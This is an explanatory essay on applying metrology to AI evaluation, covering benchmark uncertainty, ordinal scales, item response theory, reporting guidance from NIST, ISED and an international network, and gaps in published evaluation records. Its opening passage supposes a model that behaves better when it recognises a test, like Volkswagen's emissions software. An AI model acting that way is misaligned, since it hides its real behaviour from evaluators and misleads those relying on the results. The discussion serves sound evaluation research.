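Connecting a voltmeter to a battery lowers the voltage being measured, but an engineer who knows both resistances can correct the reading. If the battery has a resistance of 1 ohm, the voltmeter has a resistance of 99 ohms, and the reading is 1.485 volts, the true voltage is 1.5 volts. An evaluation result also needs correcting if the model behaves better when it recognises a test, but the evaluator has no reliable figures from which to calculate the correction.

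Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer comparison, because they reacted to being tested. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in the cars detected official emissions tests and turned the emission controls fully on only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had noticed the difference by measuring exhaust while driving. AISI similarly uses records from real coding work to check its simulations. The comparison fails on the cause, because people wrote Volkswagen's software to do this, while a model could pick up such behaviour in training without anyone intending it. In that case, there may be no document or line of code for an investigator to find.

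### Does a score measure one thing?

In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) lists several ways in which AI differs from the usual objects of physical measurement. Terms such as capability, robustness and alignment overlap or lack clear definitions, evaluators have to infer most of these properties from indirect signs, and performance depends on context. Perrier also says that AI systems change as they learn. Many products do, but a saved checkpoint changes only if someone trains it further, so evaluators can avoid this problem by naming the checkpoint they tested.

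Tensile strength has a unit, and a steel rated at 1,000 newtons per mm² withstands twice the force of one rated at 500. Rockwell hardness only ranks materials. JCGM calls such a quantity ordinal and warns that differences and ratios between its values have no physical meaning, so steel at 60 isn't twice as hard as steel at 30. A model that scores 80% on a benchmark solves twice as many of its tasks as one that scores 40%, but as a measure of coding ability the scores may only rank the two models, and they don't show that the first is twice as able.

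Even an order may not exist. Perrier points out that a single scale requires transitivity, meaning that if A is more capable than B, and B than C, then A has to be more capable than C. Suppose three models finish in these positions on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | A | B | C |
| Browsing | B | C | A |
| Mathematics | C | A | B |

Model A beats model B on two of the three benchmarks, B beats model C on two, and C beats A on two. Averaging the scores would still rank them, but the order would depend on how the evaluator weighted the benchmarks. For someone who needs a model for browsing, the separate results are more useful than the average.

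Some safety results are categories rather than amounts. For example, whether an answer is a refusal is what metrologists call a nominal property. According to JCGM, measurement doesn't apply to such properties, although people can count the cases in each category. A draft of the next edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*, which went to a vote in April 2026, adds a chapter on examining nominal properties. It includes terms for the uncertainty of a classification and for standards to check it against. These terms would suit evaluations that classify answers as refusals, particularly when a language model does the classifying.

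### Four proposals for better measurement

The criticism that AI evaluation lacks proper metrology has wide support. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which summarises research priorities from a meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries, says that current methods for assessing AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. It also distinguishes three ways in which a test can mislead. The test may pick up a quirk of test-taking, as when a model knows the answer but writes it in the wrong format; its results may not carry over to real use; or it may fail to capture an abstract idea such as deception. Metrology helps most with precision, and even a very precise test can reveal little about deception.

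*Metrology for AI* (Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2019) proposes treating a benchmark as a measuring instrument. Someone who reports a mass is expected to know the scales' precision and the smallest difference they can detect, and someone who reports that one AI system beats another should know the same about the benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, the smallest possible difference is one question in 198, or about half a percentage point, but random error is several times larger. This proposal is the easiest to adopt because an evaluator can apply it to existing benchmarks. It doesn't help the evaluator choose a harness or judge whether the questions are the right ones.

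The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in a test. Generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the larger set of similar questions from which they might have come. The two have different uncertainties. Imagine a model that always gets the same 99 GPQA-Diamond questions right and the other 99 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 50%, and running the test again would add nothing. If the questions are a random sample of a larger set, the uncertainty in its generalised accuracy is

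√(0.5 × 0.5 / 198) ≈ 3.6 points

and only new questions can reduce it. An evaluator who quotes the first uncertainty in support of a general claim is overconfident. The weak point is the assumption of a random sample. GPQA-Diamond's authors selected its questions for difficulty and quality, so it isn't obvious what larger set they represent.

Psychometrics, the measurement of mental traits, has long dealt with abilities that nobody can observe directly. In the simplest version of item response theory, a person or model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

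P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

The statistician estimates the abilities and difficulties together from everyone's answers. This can change how large an improvement looks. If all questions are equally difficult, going from 50% to 60% correct raises the estimated ability, θ, by 0.41, while going from 80% to 90% raises it by 0.81, about twice as much. METR's time horizon uses a curve of the same shape but bases each task's difficulty on how long people need to complete it.

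The formula assumes that a question is equally difficult for every test-taker of the same ability. Contamination breaks this assumption, because a question becomes easy for a model that has seen the answer. Psychometricians have methods to find questions that are unexpectedly easy for one group, and evaluators could use these methods to look for contaminated questions. The methods rely on most of the other questions being uncontaminated, so they would miss a model that had seen the whole test.

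Perrier wants to join these traditions in one theory. The theory divides an AI system into layers, from chips at the bottom to social context at the top. Physical metrology would cover quantities such as the energy a chip uses, and methods closer to psychometrics would cover behaviour such as scheming. Anyone who reports a measurement would have to state which objects it covers, which scale it uses, and which comparisons that scale permits. For example, leaderboard positions can show that one system is better than another, but not that it is twice as good.

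This would rule out some careless claims. But the paper is an outline, and it doesn't apply the whole procedure to a real benchmark or show that any measure of capability meets the conditions for a scale with equal intervals. Evaluators can adopt NIST's distinction and the advice on precision without waiting for a complete theory.

### Engineering habits worth keeping

The most useful habit may be to define the measurand first. An evaluator who has written "the share of these 63 tasks that this checkpoint solves in OpenHands with this budget" can see which claims the result supports. "Coding ability" is too vague to show this, and an evaluator who waits to make it more exact until after seeing the scores can pick a definition that suits the result.

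Engineering laboratories also test the same material and compare their results. ISO's report on tensile tests includes data on how much results vary between laboratories. AI evaluators could easily do the same with an open-weight model, because everyone can download identical weights. Suppose five evaluators test the same checkpoint with their usual software, and their scores have a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between two such evaluators' scores then has a standard deviation of 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points, so a 4-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better when each model's score comes from a different evaluator. The spread may be different for a model that depends more on its harness, so evaluators would have to repeat the test with several models and as new ones appear.

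AI evaluators can borrow the practice of publishing restricted and tuned results under separate names from computer benchmarks. They have much less reason to adopt engineering's correction factors, or its practice of testing a few specimens to judge a whole product line, because both depend on regularities that nobody has found in AI models.

Engineers also leave a safety margin when they are unsure. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can complete 50% of a set of dangerous tasks. If the true figure could be 10 points above the measured one, the developer should act at a score of 40%. If better measurement reduces that gap to 3 points, the developer can wait until 47%. Song and colleagues give this smaller margin as a reason for developers to want better metrology. The margin has to cover differences between harnesses and budgets as well as random error. For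 a test of dangerous abilities, it should also allow for attackers who find a better setup than the evaluator did.

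## What do reporting standards ask for, and do developers comply?

Unlike laboratories that run tensile tests, AI evaluators have no agreed standard to cite in their reports. Keller, Steed and Bergman work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, they write that reports on model performance often lack details readers need to judge whether the results are valid, and they count reporting standards among the field's open questions. Several organisations have still published guidance, most of it in 2026.

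### How binding is the guidance?

CAISI's draft NIST AI 800-2, released in January 2026, covers automated benchmark tests of language models and agents, from choosing a benchmark to reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's practices as preliminary and voluntary. The comment period ended on 31 March, and NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still linked to the draft in its own guide.

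Some commenters wanted the final version to cover more. Researchers at Princeton noted that the draft concentrates on what models can do and asked NIST to treat reliability as a goal in its own right. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that evaluation results increasingly inform certification, regulatory compliance and insurance. Voluntary practices could then become hard to avoid, since an insurer can require them of a customer even though NIST can't. NIST is also drafting guidance on other kinds of test. Its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), from November, invites comments until 22 February on a draft about uplift, or how much an AI system helps people do things they would otherwise struggle to do.

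The network, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, wrote its guide as advice for outside evaluators. The guide covers automated tests, mostly of capabilities, and excludes tests of agents, safeguards and how models tend to behave. For agents, it refers readers to the NIST draft and to documents by METR and others. It is therefore most directly useful for tests like GPQA-Diamond, where undisclosed settings tend to matter least.

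*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a blog post from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), recommends as much transparency as possible by default, in proportion to the system's risk and potential impact. The post is part of a series by members of the same network. It has no legal force, but it applies to evaluations of every kind.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to a legal requirement. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. According to the network, an appendix on safety and security requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result isn't due to a flaw in the test itself), external validity (the result also holds in real conditions) and reproducibility. A developer could hardly demonstrate reproducibility without a record of the harness, budget and settings,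 but that record doesn't have to be public to satisfy a regulator.

Researchers have also proposed voluntary formats, such as STREAM for reports on dangerous capabilities and Audit Cards for reports on AI audits. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) compared these with other proposals and classed both as partial reporting frameworks. Neither provides a data format for individual test runs or a standard description of the benchmark.

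### Which settings do they name?

The table compares the network's guide and the Canadian post with two lists from the EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind Evaluation Cards. The rerun check is the minimum set of details that the coalition's software looks for to assess whether someone else could repeat a test. The checklist is the coalition's advice to developers. "Partly" means that the document names some aspects of a detail or mentions it only in general terms, and "no" means that it doesn't name the detail.

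| Document | Checkpoint | Training procedure | Fine-tuning | Harness | Budget | Serving configuration | Safeguards | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's guide | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ISED's post | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Evaluation Cards' rerun check | No | No | No | For agents | Partly | No | No | No |
| EvalEval's checklist | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |

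The network's guide is the most complete of the four. It asks evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the version of the test code, the prompt templates and the settings, and to keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs. It also asks them to report whether safeguards were on, why, and whether anyone tried to get around them. It gets only a "partly" for the harness because it leaves agents to other documents. According to the network, the NIST draft discusses how to design an agent's harness and the isolated environment it runs in.

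The guide advises evaluators to check that their early results are broadly consistent with published scores, because a host may serve a faulty or compressed version of a model. But it has them do this on an exploratory set of only two to five questions. Five questions are enough to notice empty replies but too few to detect a 10-point drop in accuracy. A model that normally gets 80% right will get three or fewer out of five right about a quarter of the time, even if nothing is wrong with the host.

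ISED gives less detail on settings and more on interpretation. It asks evaluators to publish the formula or code behind a score, the version and prompt of any model that graded the answers, and the instructions given to human graders. They should also disclose any relationship with the model's developer and report a confidence interval for almost every result. For a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, ISED gives a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so another model that answers 87 correctly isn't necessarily better.

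None of the four documents calls for details of how the developer trained the model. The network comes closest by telling evaluators to consider whether a model may have been trained on a benchmark's contents or format. ISED wants evaluators to keep some test questions private to guard against the same problem. Both treat training as a possible source of error in the score, which is reasonable for outside evaluators because they usually can't see the training records.

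Annex XI of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training process, among other things, for the regulator, but separately from evaluation results. NIST has also drafted a document on how to describe datasets and models, which it intends to propose as a voluntary standard. A reader would have to combine such documentation with the evaluation report to tell whether a benchmark score came from better training or from practice on the test.

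### Records that software can read

Guidance on what to disclose doesn't specify where to disclose it. Developers report settings in footnotes, system cards, blog posts and log files, and a reader comparing 50 models has to search all of these places. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes a common format that stores a result as a single JSON document, a structured text file that software can read. The format has fields for temperature, maximum answer length, prompt template, reasoning setting, and whether the developer or an outsider ran the test. It can optionally store the model's answer to each question. Converters produce these files automatically from leaderboards and the logs of popular evaluation software. Anyone can contribute to the public database, which covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

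Reuel and colleagues built Evaluation Cards on top of this format. To decide what a card should contain, they reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice, extracted 730 recommendations and interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy staff. They kept the items likely to appear in published reports, because forms filled in by hand have rarely been widely adopted. The software uses existing results and descriptions and shows readers which entries are missing, but it doesn't assign grades or set a pass mark.

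This choice makes the cards practical, but it leaves out pilot runs and advance commitments. Reuel and colleagues leave those to preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they collect data. If an evaluator tries 20 prompts and reports the best, a card can describe that prompt accurately without mentioning the other 19. A link to a preregistered plan could reveal them, but the field for such a link was empty throughout their database.

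*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) recommends a separate card for each scored task, because tasks within one cybersecurity benchmark can differ in their prompts, settings, method of extracting answers and rules for which questions count towards the total. A separate record for each run gives the model's identity, how it was served and the results. A benchmark with ten tasks and 50 models would then need ten task cards, which the 500 run records could refer to instead of repeating the same information.

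### How much do published results leave out?

Reuel and colleagues used their software to check 101,955 public results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They matched different names for the same model, grouped the results by model, benchmark and metric, and applied the rerun check to each of the 50,461 groups. The check looks for the temperature and the maximum answer length. For agents, it also looks for the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.

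At least one of these details was missing in 48,698 groups (96.5%). The maximum answer length was missing in 95.6% and the temperature in 93.9%. For agents, the plan and the limits were missing in every case.

These are gaps in a database, and the original reports may contain more. The software collects results from logs, leaderboards and contributors, so it can miss a setting that a developer mentions only in a system card. Some evaluators do publish their limits. AISI, for example, says how many tokens it allowed in its simulated cyberattacks. When a field is empty in every record, the converters most likely don't fill it in. The 96.5% figure therefore measures how much a reader can learn from the structured record, and it probably overstates how much developers leave undisclosed.

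However, the check is lenient. A result can pass even if the developer doesn't report the checkpoint, host, prompt or state of the safeguards. For a chatbot test, reporting two numbers is enough to pass. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers* reports that only about 3% of scores have complete setup documentation, and advises developers to publish the harness version, random seeds and a link to runnable code.

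Reuel and colleagues also compared developers with outside evaluators on 180 model-benchmark pairs that both had reported. On average, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers' records contained none. Some of this difference may again come from how the database collects results, since outsiders often run standard software that saves its settings, while developers tend to publish a table of scores. But the difference can't be due to one side reporting on more obscure benchmarks, because the comparison covers the same models and benchmarks for both.

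Documentation of the benchmarks themselves looked even worse. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the information in a 28-field list, or about three fields. However, only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description for the software to draw on, so the median benchmark had none, and many of its fields were bound to be empty. The result shows that most benchmarks lack a structured description, but not how well their original papers explain them.

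### Few scores have a second source

The simplest way to check a published score is to compare it with someone else's result, but one is rarely available. In the same collection, 98.2% of model-benchmark combinations had results from only one party. Outside checks were least common on agent benchmarks, where harnesses matter most. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on these benchmarks, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks.

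Only 181 combinations of model, benchmark and metric had scores from more than one organisation. For 94 of them (51.9%), the scores differed by more than 5%. That threshold doesn't account for chance. On a mathematics competition with 30 questions, two more correct answers raise a score by 6.7 percentage points. The 181 combinations also aren't a random sample, since evaluators may be more likely to repeat a test when a score looks surprising. Epoch AI repeated the GPQA-Diamond tests itself with many runs, and its scores were mostly close to the developers' scores.

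Developers also choose different tests. Across 139 model releases in 2025, they reported results on 231 benchmarks, and 146 of them (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's releases. Even perfect documentation wouldn't make those scores comparable across developers, because no other developer reported a score on the same benchmark. A buyer would need someone to run the other models on the same test.

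None of these figures can show whether the new guidance works, because they describe what developers did when hardly anyone had told them what to report. Reuel and colleagues published their results in June 2026, a month before the network released its guide, and most of the scores they collected are older.

### A record for one score

Reuel and colleagues use the example claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Their software traces the claim through five levels, from a family of benchmarks down to a metric. The table shows which details this adds to the claim and which it leaves unspecified.

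| Detail | In the claim | After tracing it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5 | GPT-5 |
| Collection that includes the result | Unknown | Artificial Analysis |
| Test | MATH | MATH-500, listed under advanced mathematics |
| Metric | Unknown | Accuracy |
| Checkpoint | Unknown | Unknown |
| Test questions in the training data | Unknown | Unknown |
| Prompt and harness | Unknown | Unknown |
| Reasoning effort and maximum answer length | Unknown | Unknown |
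| Attempts per question | Unknown | Unknown |
| Host and numerical precision | Unknown | Unknown |
| Safeguards | Unknown | Unknown |

The trace identifies the test but not the model's configuration. Identifying the test is useful because MATH-500 is a selection from the full MATH benchmark, and a score on one can't be substituted for a score on the other. If the result covers all 500 problems, 0.994 means the model got 497 right.

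The score is so close to the maximum that most of the missing settings can't have lowered it much. They would still matter to someone who wants to know how much compute the result took, since the model may have needed its highest reasoning effort. The most important unknown is whether the model saw the MATH problems in training, since they have been public since 2021. A complete list of settings wouldn't reveal this.

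A published result can include far more detail than this. ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra list the harness, the reasoning effort, the set of games and the cost of each run.

### Trade secrets

Developers have good reasons to keep training data and some of their software private, but these reasons don't apply to most of the details missing from evaluation reports. A competitor learns very little from the maximum answer length or the number of attempts. Outside evaluators choose many of these settings themselves and have nothing to protect. It is harder to decide whether developers should disclose their own harnesses, unreleased checkpoints or anything about training.

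For these, a developer can disclose details to a few people instead of to everyone. ISED distinguishes three audiences that can each receive a different amount of detail: the public, trusted bodies such as governments and evaluation networks, and the developer of the tested model. Governments already test models on confidential terms. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models, and that developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. CAISI's latest agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, also allow tests in classified settings. CAISI is working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential.

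Confidential disclosure helps a government decide whether a model is dangerous, but it is much less useful to a company choosing between two products. The company sees only the reviewer's summary and has to trust that the reviewer checked the right things. A developer that shares its harness only with reviewers can still tell the public that it used its own harness, state the limits it set, and report the model's score in a standard harness.

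### Dangerous details and leaked questions

Publishing some details could help people cause harm. A biology test may contain instructions for making a weapon, and readers could repeat a successful jailbreak from a full report of it. ISED recommends that evaluators withhold such material from the public but explain how they built and checked the dataset, perhaps with invented examples. Evaluators can give the attack itself to the developer, who needs it to fix the problem. Reporting which checkpoint was tested, the token limit and whether the filters were on rarely carries this risk.

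ISED suggests limiting the contamination of ordinary test questions by keeping some private and comparing a model's scores on the private and public ones. It adds that developers can generate similar practice questions from the public ones, so the risk won't fall much unless a large proportion of the questions is private.

The comparison requires a large test. Suppose an evaluator publishes half of a 200-question benchmark and keeps the other half. For a model that gets about 50% right, the difference between the two halves has a standard error of

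√(0.25/100 + 0.25/100) ≈ 0.07, or 7 points.

A 10-point gain from having seen the public questions might not stand out. With 2,000 questions, the standard error would be about 2.2 points, so a gain that large would be obvious.

Readers also can't repeat a test whose questions are private, or check those questions for faults as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. An independent party therefore needs access to the private questions, and ISED thinks the members of the network are well suited to this role.

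### The cost to small evaluators

The network acknowledges that outside evaluators are often short of money and staff. It leaves open which of its recommendations these evaluators should prioritize, and whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice. Following all of its recommendations would include running each question several times, comparing automatic grades with human ones, and having people read the transcripts.

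Most of that cost is for running a better test, and very little is for describing it. Evaluation software such as Inspect, an open-source program that the network recommends, sends the requests to the model and logs the results. The evaluator can then run the log through a converter and publish the file. Reporting a confidence interval requires no additional runs. A small evaluator who can afford only one harness can therefore still name it and limit the claim to that harness.

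The log is also more useful to readers than a longer written report, particularly if it includes the result for each question. Suppose two models answer the same 500 questions, and the first gets 415 right (83%) and the second 435 (87%). In one case, the second model solves everything the first does and 20 more, so its lead is very unlikely to be due to chance. In another case, the second solves 70 questions that the first misses, and the first solves 50 that the second misses. The lead is still 20, but if the models were equally good, it would vary by chance with a standard deviation of √120, or about 11, so it is fairly weak evidence that the second model is better. The published percentages and their separate confidence intervals are the same in both cases, so readers need the results for each question to tell the cases apart.

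Full logs can't always be public because they may contain private test questions, dangerous answers or a customer's data. An evaluator can still number the questions and publish whether the model got each one right, which is all this comparison requires.

### Rules that go out of date

A list of settings can become outdated faster than a standards body can revise it. The rerun check in Evaluation Cards tests whether a record reports temperature and answer length, which were among the main choices when models only answered questions. On ARC-AGI-3, much larger effects came from a harness that kept the model's private reasoning and condensed its history. A record could name the harness and pass the check without mentioning either feature. The EvalEval Coalition's longer disclosure list for developers includes the reasoning budget, context handling and number of attempts.

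ISED warns that overly rigid rules could encourage gaming or hold back innovation, and wants report templates to remain flexible. But if templates are too flexible, developers can leave out whatever looks unfavourable. A workable compromise is a short, versioned list of compulsory fields, plus a general duty to report any other setting that the evaluator knows changed the result. Software can compare records using the compulsory fields, and the general duty covers features nobody had thought of when the list was written.

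Results also go out of date, often within months of a model's release. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) says that after an update, evaluators can often reuse the task definitions, the scoring procedure and evidence about unchanged parts of the system. If the model itself has changed materially, claims about its answers need new evidence. Evaluators can save money by fixing the version under test, logging changes and repeating a small set of tests after each update. How much they repeat should depend on the stakes and how much they know about the change. If a provider won't freeze a version or explain what it has changed, the evaluator has to make a narrower claim.

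Good records reduce the work of retesting an AI system. If an evaluator knows that only the system prompt has changed, they can concentrate on the tests that depend on it. Without that information, they have to assume that anything might be different, even if the product has the same name.

### Can readers trust the record?

A complete record can still be false. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined evaluation services from three cloud vendors, including Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, and found that none signs its results cryptographically. A digital signature would let readers check who issued a report and whether anyone had altered it since. Without one, they have to trust the publisher to be honest and to include everything. According to the paper, descriptive reports are ready for use today, but verifiable ones still need research.

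Signatures would solve only part of the problem. A developer could run an evaluation ten times and sign an accurate log of the best run without disclosing the others. A signature also can't show that the questions were fair or that the model hadn't already seen them.

An independent rerun of an evaluation tests the developer's claim directly, and NIST has started a programme that will make some reruns easier. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, developers can submit models for tests on data they never see, with the same metrics and scoring for every model. Organisations with suitable data can contribute it and learn how leading models perform on it. The first tests cover models that process both images and text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Because the data stays private, a good score can't come from memorised questions. But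 participation is voluntary, and results on new questions can't confirm or refute the figures in a developer's announcement.

To check a published score, an outsider has to repeat the test in the same configuration. Epoch AI couldn't explain the 10-point gap between its score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Anthropic's because it didn't know the original settings. With a log of the original run, it could have compared the prompts and settings with its own and changed those that differed, one at a time, until the scores agreed.
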